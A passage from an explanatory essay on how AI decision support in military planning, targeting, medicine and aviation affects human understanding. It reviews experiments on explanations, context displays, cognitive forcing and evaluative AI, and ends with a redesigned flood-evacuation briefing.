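In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) of the U.S. Army War College argues that these systems will change what a staff does as well as how fast it works. He expects machines to take over much of the work of sorting data, detecting anomalies and suggesting explanations. Commanders and staffs would then spend less time assembling the picture and more time working out what it means, judging risks and deciding what to do.

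In his invented opening example, software detects that some armoured vehicles are dispersed too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suspect that the formation is a feint, or that it is protecting something valuable such as air defences. They tell the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. They also keep collecting sensor data from the area, and the software refines its analysis as the evidence comes in. The soldiers propose the explanations and choose what further evidence to look for, which is much the kind of work that people need to do according to Klein's data-frame theory. The example shows that supplied context can leave room for that work.

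It is unclear whether real staffs will use any time saved to think about what the facts mean. Pfaff cites a 2024 report that the fire support element of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did with 20 people what had taken significantly more in the Iraq War. That is evidence that the work needed fewer people, but those 20 may have processed more targets rather than spent more time on interpretation. A former senior military official quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* says the pressure to find more targets grows in every conflict.

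Pfaff also objects to judging such systems by reliability alone. If software labels a shape in an image as a tank, an analyst can check the image, and after enough checks the Army will know how far to trust the label. Nobody can check a plan or a forecast of enemy intentions this way before acting on it. Even the outcome can mislead, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) therefore proposes assessing how well people, software and procedures together fit their environment. This means asking whether they present the relevant facts accurately and intelligibly, whether they produce plausible explanations, and whether feedback leads people to revise those explanations.

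His other reason resembles Bainbridge's. Drawing on an argument by Zerilli and others, he warns that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people who leave mental work to it may become less attentive and less competent.

Fit seems a better standard than reliability for judging understanding, because it at least covers whether the people using the picture can understand it. However, Pfaff's measures are proposals, and there are no results yet from headquarters that scored well or badly on them. A headquarters might also fit its environment well even if its commander understands little, which is also a problem with distributed situation awareness.

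Pfaff says that predators need to catch only enough of the prey they chase to survive. That tolerance for error is sensible when guessing an enemy's intentions, but not when listing buildings to strike. He would presumably agree, because he keeps the reliability standard for identifying objects. Judging by Minab, that standard also has to cover the databases and the people who update them.

### Plans that look finished

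Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, has used language models in real planning, mostly Claude through Maven. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) worries that the models produce orderly, balanced plans in which nobody has chosen what matters most, and this concerns him more than factual errors do.

Denzel argues that the hardest decisions in a campaign are about priorities. A command may have to keep its forces ready, look after an alliance and support diplomacy, without enough people or money to do all three properly. More information won't settle which should give way, so someone with authority has to choose and accept the consequences. A language model can easily write a plan that gives each objective its own neat paragraph. Before such models existed, writing a coherent plan took so long that planners had to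 dwell on the conflicts. Now a staff can have one in minutes and brief it before anyone has faced the choice. Denzel says he has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision.

The flood officer could have the same problem. Suppose her briefing recommends evacuating the district, protecting the pumping station and resting the night crews. Each recommendation is reasonable, but if she has enough people for only two of them, the briefing has left out the decision she needs to make.

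Denzel's team made use of the models' weakness by having them write several accounts of what U.S. Forces Japan is for. Each account was coherent only because it put one of the command's roles below the others. The accounts failed in different places, so the planners could see where the roles conflicted. They recommended that the commander stop looking for a single account and accept three roles, each with its own missions. The supplied context seems to have improved the staff's understanding, since they learned about their command by comparing accounts they hadn't written. But Denzel took part in the work he describes, and there was no second team planning without a model. The planners were also experienced and already suspicious of tidy plans, so they may have learned more from the exercise than others would.

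Less experienced users have done worse at the Army War College. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two events in July 2025 at which participants used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o. In a wargame about the Pacific, instructors had discouraged a team from using the model at the start, but the team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan it produced looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the problem about thirty minutes into play, and one member still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think that fixating on this first plan delayed the team's corrections and nearly made it lose the game.

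This looks like automation bias, and it resembles the behavior of the airline pilots who kept returning to a route the computer had suggested. But the team found the error itself, and a confident colleague might have anchored the discussion just as badly.

At the other event, students on a course for Army strategists wrote policy proposals in response to an imagined Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students mentioned Taiwan, and the model didn't bring it up either. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that language models can't reason abductively, meaning they can't come up with an explanation or possibility that nothing in their data has prepared them for.

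That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The students missed Taiwan too, but that doesn't show that people can't reason abductively. GPT-4o was also an old model by late 2026. The event shows only that a model once failed to raise a consideration its users had overlooked, which matters because staffs may rely on it to do so. Pfaff, by contrast, thinks AI is particularly valuable for abductive reasoning. The disagreement is partly about which tasks the AI performs. In his example, the soldiers propose explanations and the software helps test them, whereas the students would have needed the model to raise the possibility unprompted.

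Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They report no scores for participants' understanding, and two events can't show how often such things happen.

### Arguments for caution and for wider use

Emelia Probasco and her colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, group the limits of AI decision support into scope, data and people. Scope is a limit because a system may fail when conditions differ from those in its training data, and some questions, such as what an enemy will do, remain uncertain however good the system is. Data are a limit because there have been few wars to learn from and enemies try to deceive. People tend to accept what a machine tells them, especially under stress, and language models can present false information confidently. CSET recommends training and testing operators, recertifying units regularly and recording incidents.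 These precautions are reasonable, but they come from analysis of the systems, and CSET does not claim that experiments have shown they work.

Some people would extend AI support to the decision whether to go to war. They argue that military advisers in a crisis are short of time and often of sleep, and that they rely on intuition anyway. Sjøgren (2022) interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, and concluded that they made key planning decisions by professional judgment, discretion and intuition. An AI system could narrow many courses of action to a few worth developing, draw diagrams that make relationships on the ground easier to picture, or use a wearable device to warn advisers that they are too tired to think clearly.

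The three kinds of help carry different risks. Narrowing the options means deciding what the advisers will never consider, and CSET's point about scarce data applies strongly to it. A diagram could help the advisers as ecological displays helped reactor operators, if its designer picks the right relationships to show. The fatigue warning doesn't describe the crisis, so it can't misrepresent it, but it requires the advisers to accept monitoring of their bodies. All of this is an argument that benefits are possible, but it doesn't show that they outweigh the risks, and it includes no trial in which advisers judged a crisis better with such help.

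Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's command for military transformation, is more cautious. In remarks reported by Washington Technology in March 2026, he said that people who use AI more will use their brains differently. They will therefore need to be able to criticise what it shows them to avoid being fooled by a "false presentation of things". This is his opinion, and he gave no measurements. It fits the experiments on automation bias, but those don't establish how large the effect is in a NATO headquarters.

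### Summaries of patients' records

A patient with years of hospital stays can have hundreds of notes, and a physician may have a few minutes to read them before seeing the patient. A summary written by a language model gives her the main points quickly. Researchers have tested the quality of such summaries more directly than anyone has publicly tested Maven's briefings.

*Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of 100 hospital stays, each summarized by both a physician and a language model. Twenty-two physicians reviewed the summaries without knowing which were which, and rated the two kinds about equally overall. The model's summaries were more concise but less comprehensive, and had about three errors each, compared with about two in the physicians'. So physicians' summaries are a flawed standard for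 judging a model's, and a summary can read well while leaving more out.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence System to Optimize Clinician Review of Patient Records*, Chi and colleagues (2021) asked 12 gastroenterologists to answer questions from patients' records. When software had organised the record, they took about 18% less time and answered about as accurately. With 12 physicians, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of accuracy. The software also organised the documents rather than summarising them, so the result may not carry over to summaries.

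Neither study tested whether physicians understood the case. Williams and colleagues scored the text. Chi and colleagues came closer, but their physicians could look up each answer, and a physician can find a blood result without understanding what it means for the diagnosis. Unlike the Polish endoscopy study, neither study followed physicians for months.

A single wrong word in a summary can mislead a physician. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy* (Goodman, Yi and Morgan, 2024) describes a language model that added "fever" when summarising a report that mentioned chills and a dry cough. Fever could complete the usual picture of pneumonia, and a physician who recognises it may stop looking for other explanations.

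Some physicians would object even to accurate summaries, because they consider reading the chart part of making a diagnosis. Suppose a woman arrives breathless, and an accurate summary says that she has heart failure and has been admitted three times this year. Her notes, read in order, show that each admission came soon after she took ibuprofen for a sore knee, and ibuprofen can worsen heart failure by making the body retain fluid. The summary left out the knee because it seemed trivial compared with her heart failure. A physician reading the notes might have made the connection, because she would have been forming and testing explanations as she read. The model had to choose which details to include before the physician had formed any explanation.

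This is a good argument against relying only on a summary, but it assumes that the physician reads the notes carefully and in order. With hundreds of notes and ten minutes, she will skim and may never reach the page about the knee. Earlier physicians' labels can also mislead her, since she may look no further if every note has "heart failure" at the top. A language model that can search the whole record could find the ibuprofen in seconds if she asked what had happened before each admission, but she would have to think of asking. The argument therefore supports reading the parts of the record that bear on a diagnosis she is considering, but it does not show that she has to read everything.

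### Time, feedback and the chance to check

The same kind of summary may do more harm in one setting than another because its users differ in how much time they have, how soon they learn of mistakes, and what other information they can look at.

| Task | Time to decide | Feedback on mistakes | Other ways to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving targets in a fast campaign | Often very little | Quick on whether a missile hit, slow on whether the target was what it seemed | Fresh imagery, other databases |
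| Planning a campaign | Weeks or months | Years later, if ever | Colleagues with different priorities |
| Assessing a patient on admission | Minutes to hours | Some test results within hours, but the physician may not see the patient after discharge | The patient, the full record, further tests |

Physicians are generally in the best position to catch a bad summary. The breathless woman can tell her physician that her knee hurts, but nobody at Central Command could call the school to check. A physician who learns the next morning that a diagnosis was wrong can also reread the summary and see what it left out. Campaign planners have time to check facts, but Denzel worries about a choice that was never made, which checking facts won't reveal. Even if a campaign goes badly, planners may never know whether the plan was at fault.

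People approving targets have the least time, and their errors can have terrible consequences. They may also learn little from their successes, because a strike that destroys the building on the list looks successful unless someone finds out what the building was.

The gap between deployment and measurement is also clearest in targeting. Maven has more than 100,000 users, yet in March Washington Technology found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects the people using it. A former senior military official suggested that the urgency of deployment might be the reason. An official at Anthropic said the company had not validated that its model could reliably compile target lists and had no way of knowing how the military was using it. The gap is smaller in hospitals because researchers have counted the errors in some summaries, but those counts don't measure what a physician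 could still explain about her patient with the summary closed.

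## How can context be supplied so that the person still understands?

A briefing can be designed so that the reader still does some of the thinking. It might give reasons without a recommendation, show the conditions the system worked from, or set out the evidence for two explanations instead of one. It might also arrive before there is anything to decide, or the system might ask for the reader's view before giving its own. Researchers have tried all of these designs, mostly on lay people in short online tasks and occasionally on pilots or physicians. Most studies scored people's decisions, so the results show less about how well people understood the problem.

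### Giving reasons without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two pictured meals contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions about different meals. Participants answered the first question without help, the second with some form of help, and the third without help to test whether they had learned the fact.

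Gajos and Mamykina expressed improvement as a share of the improvement possible, so someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5. The last column shows improvement on facts for which participants never had help and learned only whether their answers were right.

| Help from a simulated AI | Participants | Improvement with the help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards on facts without help |
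| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions, but only the explanation on its own reliably increased what people knew afterwards. A replication with new participants gave the same result. The explanation was a single sentence about a food. When it came with a recommendation, people could pick the recommended meal and ignore the sentence. Without a recommendation, they had to use the sentence to work out which meal to pick.

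People also learned from the same sentence when they saw it after answering, along with whether they had been right (0.32 to 0.35). Those who answered first and then saw the AI's advice got the explanation at about the same point, but learned nothing measurable from it. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that these participants may simply have accepted or rejected the advice. If so, the flood officer might learn a good deal from an explanation the next morning, when she knows what time the riverside road flooded.

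The task was easier than hers. One sentence was nearly enough to answer each question, the AI was always right, and the final test came within minutes. People who enjoy mental effort also learned more from the explanations than others (0.39 versus 0.26).

In the flood case, a system using this method would tell the officer that the riverside road floods at 4.1 metres and that clearing the district takes eight hours with one road, but not that she must start by 18:45. She would have to work out how the facts connect, which is what she most needs to understand. She might fail to do so and settle on 21:00, even though the system had the right answer. That is a serious drawback, and it grows as the deadline approaches.

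### Showing the conditions behind the advice

Many systems explain how they reached a recommendation, but a system can instead show people the circumstances it took into account and let them judge for themselves. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) tested this with 90 people who had to decide whether a probe should try to land on Mars. Everyone saw six charts of the planned descent, and some also saw the positions of the navigation satellites, the location of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Participants made a decision, saw the decision of a simulated AI, and could then change their own.

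Before they knew the AI's decision, people who had seen the conditions agreed with it 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for people who had not. After they knew it, agreement was about 90% in every group. Because this AI was always right, the results are better read as showing that context helped people find the right answer by themselves. Srivastava and colleagues instead conclude that people without context relied too much on the AI, since they switched to its answer more often, but switching was correct here.

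*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) describes a later experiment with an AI that was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. It compared four groups among 180 participants: one had no help, one saw the conditions, one saw a one-sentence explanation of the AI's choice, and one saw both. About 70% of decisions were right without help, and about 80% were right with any of the three kinds of help. Final agreement with the AI did not differ reliably between groups. Even with help, people followed roughly 40% of the AI's wrong suggestions.

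Participants who saw only the explanation switched to the AI's answer slightly more often than those who saw the conditions. Srivastava and Feigh take this to mean that context reduces over-reliance, but they report no direct test of context against explanation. They report a p-value below .0001 for all four groups together, but their test statistic corresponds to about .02. They also reused data from earlier experiments for the groups with no help and with context, so they did not assign people to all four groups at the same time.

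The comparison also favoured context in other ways. The AI failed in certain weather, which only people who were shown the conditions could see. Those people also had to judge whether the conditions were safe, and then learned the AI's judgment of this, which was always correct. Srivastava and Feigh say that context helped people pinpoint when the AI erred, but the support for this comes from an earlier experiment in the series. The later one did not measure this separately.

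This still suggests that if a flood agency knows when its system tends to fail, it should show the officer whether those conditions currently hold. For example, if the forecast goes wrong whenever the reservoir releases water, the agency should show the state of the reservoir next to the forecast. Participants took longer when they had more to look at, though most of the extra time came from a separate requirement to mark each of the six charts as good or bad.

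### Starting before anything has gone wrong

Help that first appears during an emergency gives people little chance to think about it. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) therefore compared it with help that runs throughout a flight. In a simulator, 32 professional pilots chose where to land when they could not reach their destination or when continuing was unwise.

Zhang and colleagues gave all the pilots a tablet that listed nearby airports with their runways, weather and distance, but its other features differed between four groups of eight. The first group could open only the plain list, and only once the trouble had started. The second group had the same list at that point, along with recommendations for up to three airports. The third group had continuous support, so they could use the list from the beginning of the scenario and see possible problems, such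 as a wet runway, marked in yellow or red, but they got no recommendations. The fourth group had continuous support and then recommendations in the emergency.

In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the other aircraft bound for Hamburg, which might all go there too. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

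| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
| --- | --- |
| Plain list | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Pilots given only recommendations did worse than those given the plain list (one-sided p = .02). The difference between six and three out of eight could easily be chance (exact test, p ≈ .31), so it does not establish that continuous support protected pilots from the bad recommendation. Half the pilots with continuous support also chose Hanover, although the system had not recommended it to them. It had coloured Berlin's slightly wet runway red, and pilots found the colour hard to ignore even when they thought the runway was fine. A warning colour can evidently influence people's choices much as a recommendation does.

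The benefit of an early start was mostly speed. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland. Many pilots with both kinds of support had already picked Casablanca for anything urgent, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. They decided an average of 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone, who still had to check the suggested airport. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). It also excludes the time spent preparing, because Zhang and colleagues started the clock when the pilot turned to the system in the emergency.

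Preparation did not always help pilots when something went wrong. After an engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine and then had to reorient themselves because the aircraft had moved. They were also unprepared for the closure of Hamburg, because they had mostly planned for emergencies that required a quick landing.

In interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots wondered exactly what the system's figures included, for example whether the time to an airport covered the approach. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. The flood officer would probably have similar questions, such as whether "five hours to clear the district" includes the care home.

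For her, continuous support could be a display she watches from the morning on, perhaps an ecological one that plots the river's level against the heights at which each road floods. It would take a few minutes of her attention in each quiet hour and should save time later, but it may not help much on a day without quiet hours.

### Evidence for and against rival explanations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed that systems should help people examine hypotheses instead of giving them conclusions. He calls this evaluative AI and drew partly on Klein's data-frame theory. The system may rule out unlikely explanations or suggest new ones, but the person chooses which to explore and asks for the evidence for and against it. If the flood officer suspected a reservoir release, the system would show her the evidence for and against it, and would do the same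 for rain if she asked.

The first tests of the idea had conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared evidence for each possibility with recommendations and with explanations alone, in a task where people classified house prices as low, medium or high. People given the evidence made better decisions and took no longer. They were also less likely than people with explanations alone to reject the AI when it was right.

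Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated how likely each was to earn more than the median income. He graded the estimates with the Brier score,

(1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of individuals, pᵢ is the estimated probability for individual i, and oᵢ is 1 if that individual did earn more than the median and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Perfect estimates score 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

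| Help | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but not the extra 10 to 16 seconds that people took when they had evidence. Kornowicz also asked participants how they had reached their estimates. Among those who worked alone, 92% mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, such as age or a university degree, compared with 55% of those who could request evidence. He suspects that the people who could request evidence left some of the thinking to the system, but they also had the AI to write about and may just have written less about everything else.

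This was a hard test of the idea. The AI's own score was 0.178, not much better than people working alone, so its evidence could add little. There were also only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. A flood, by contrast, can have several causes at once, and an experienced officer would bring her own hypotheses. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will reason well about evidence just because a system presents both sides.

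### Asking for the person's view first

Skilled weather forecasters look at the observations before they read the computer's forecast, and a decision support system can require all its users to do the same. Researchers call this kind of design, which interrupts quick judgment, cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs have the same purpose.

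Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button.

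On the meals that the AI got wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion identified the right ingredient to replace 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore closed a little less than half of the gap between seeing the suggestion immediately and having no AI. Over all the meals, people did no better with forcing than without it (57% against 56%), although both groups did better than people with no AI (42%). Forcing probably made people reject some good suggestions along with the bad ones.

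These figures pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so they don't isolate the benefit of answering first. In the experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, people who answered first made better decisions with the AI's help but showed no measurable learning. Writing down her own deadline may therefore help protect an officer against a bad briefing without making her better at reading raw reports.

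Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted their system most also tended to do worst when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy mental effort with those who enjoy it less. Among those who enjoy it, forcing raised the share of entirely correct answers on meals the AI got wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace (21 and 17 percentage points), so the benefit may be more even than the first comparison suggests.

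Some of the pilots in Zhang's study suggested that the system show its recommendations only after they had made their own decision. One compared seeing the recommendation first to a captain naming his favourite airport first, after which the first officer is likely to say they agree.

### What a single cue can do

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that designers think of an AI display as a collection of separate cues, each of which may affect a person's reasoning differently. Examples include a risk score, a count of what other doctors did in similar cases, and the mere mention of a treatment.

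Researchers observed six intensive-care teams on their rounds, then had 25 physicians think aloud about four difficult cases of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each physician used a different AI display for each of three cases and no AI for the fourth.

For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid, but the displays gave different information about them. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered giving diuretics, and nine of those twelve decided to. Only one of the six who worked without AI considered them. With so few people, the difference might be due to chance (exact test, p ≈ .07), but it is consistent with what happened with Berlin's red runway. A system that recommends nothing still influences people by what it mentions, and an option it never mentions may not occur to them.

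Some displays flagged unusual features of the patient. One woman's record listed a history of heart valve disease, but her latest scan showed none. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for further signs to resolve the contradiction and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. A list of the features she shared with similar patients didn't visibly influence any of the physicians. Data-frame theory can explain this difference, since facts that don't fit an explanation give people a reason to question it, unlike typical facts. Several physicians wanted to see such flags only after they had formed their own impression.

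Sivaraman and colleagues did not test whether any of these decisions were right, but they offer a plausible reason why experiments on AI explanations conflict. One team found that people decided better when the system showed them similar examples than when it showed which features mattered, and another found the reverse. But in the first experiment the examples also revealed whether the AI had been right about them, and in the second the display of features pointed people to one region of an X-ray. These extra cues may have mattered more than the type of explanation.

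### Links, omissions and competing accounts

Melumad and Yun found that people still reported shallower knowledge from an AI summary when it came with live links, which vendors often present as the safeguard against a bad summary. Kornowicz comes closest to counting how many people look at the evidence. One group of 91 participants could open the evidence for and against with two buttons, and 57 of them opened both in every round. They stood to earn more for accurate estimates, and the evidence was one click away on the same page. An officer who has forty linked reports and is interrupted by phone calls will probably open a smaller share.

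None of the experiments described so far tested a briefing that states what it left out. The reason to include such a statement is that the right conclusion from three alarming reports about an embankment depends on how many reports there were in total. It would take seconds to read. But Skitka's students ignored the word "Verify" next to each instruction, and a standard notice that "some reports have been omitted" might have as little effect. A specific notice, such as "three other reports about the embankment, all reassuring", at least gives the officer information to use.

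There is also no controlled test of giving people several complete accounts of the same situation, each with a different emphasis. Denzel's planners found it useful to compare such accounts, but no comparison group worked from a single account. Evaluative AI is the most similar approach with experimental results, which are mixed. Reading several accounts would also take more time than either of the other two approaches.

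### What developers ask of their models

An agency that builds its briefing system on a commercial language model also inherits the developer's rules for how the model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its February 2025 version, tells models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as forms of steering. A section added later that year covers the user's ties to other people and discourages emotional dependence on the assistant. Emotional dependence is a different problem from an officer losing the ability to read a gauge.

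Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes closer to her case. Under it, the models should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting their own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

Neither rule settles how to brief a flood officer. If she tells the system to report anything worrying, the slant in its reports comes from her instruction, not from an agenda built into the model. Whether she would endorse relying on the system depends on whether her agency expects her to manage without it. The agency would have to give the model that information.

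Both companies have published tests of how even-handedly their models respond to political prompts written from opposing sides. A good result on these tests is weak evidence about flood summaries, because it doesn't show whether a model leaves out reassuring reports.

### The flood briefing, rewritten

The four lines the officer received at 14:00 were accurate, but they led her to a deadline of 21:00 instead of the correct 18:45. The version below uses methods that have some support and marks those that don't. The times and the details about the reservoir, upstream gauges and reports are invented. The times assume an experienced officer who isn't interrupted.

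| Part | What the officer sees | Added time | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts that bear on one another | The gauge reads 3.2 metres and is rising 15 centimetres an hour. The embankment holds to 5.0 metres. The riverside road floods at 4.1. Clearing the district takes five hours with both roads and eight with one. | 1 minute | Better decisions and some learning (Gajos and Mamykina) |
| What the figures assume | The river keeps rising at the same rate. The care home moves as fast as everyone else. | 1 minute | Context improved decisions (Srivastava and Feigh) |
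| Two explanations | Rain: heavy falls in the hills since midnight, but one of three upstream gauges hasn't risen. Reservoir release: the reservoir was nearly full yesterday, but its operator has reported no release. | 2 minutes | Mixed results for rival hypotheses (Kornowicz); unusual facts prompt a second look (Sivaraman and colleagues) |
| What is missing | This briefing uses 11 of 40 reports. Three of the others concern the embankment, and all three are reassuring. | ½ minute | Untested |
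| A source to open | The highways report on the riverside road | 1 minute | Many people may not open it |
| A question | When must the evacuation start, and what would change that? | 3 minutes | Fewer people follow bad advice (Buçinca and colleagues) |
| The system's answer, after hers | 18:45, because the riverside road floods at 20:00 | ½ minute | As above |

This takes nine minutes in total, compared with perhaps half a minute for the four lines. If she has also watched a running display since the morning, she will already know most of the first row and can go faster. A system that kept track of what she knew, like the assistant in the drone experiment, could leave those facts out, but it might be wrong about what she knows.

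The last two rows matter most if she gets the time wrong, for example by entering 21:00. If the system only displayed 18:45, she might accept it without understanding why. It would be better to show her both times and ask which fact explains the difference, so that she has to identify the road herself. That step is a guess based on what Gajos and Mamykina found about explanations without recommendations. Researchers have not tested it, or the seven parts together, and people may skim a long briefing that they would have read carefully in pieces.

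At 14:00 she can spare nine minutes, because the evacuation doesn't have to begin for almost five hours. If the same reports reach her at 18:30, she no longer has that time, so the briefing should open with the instruction to start the evacuation by 18:45 and the one reason for it. She can read the rest once the buses are moving.
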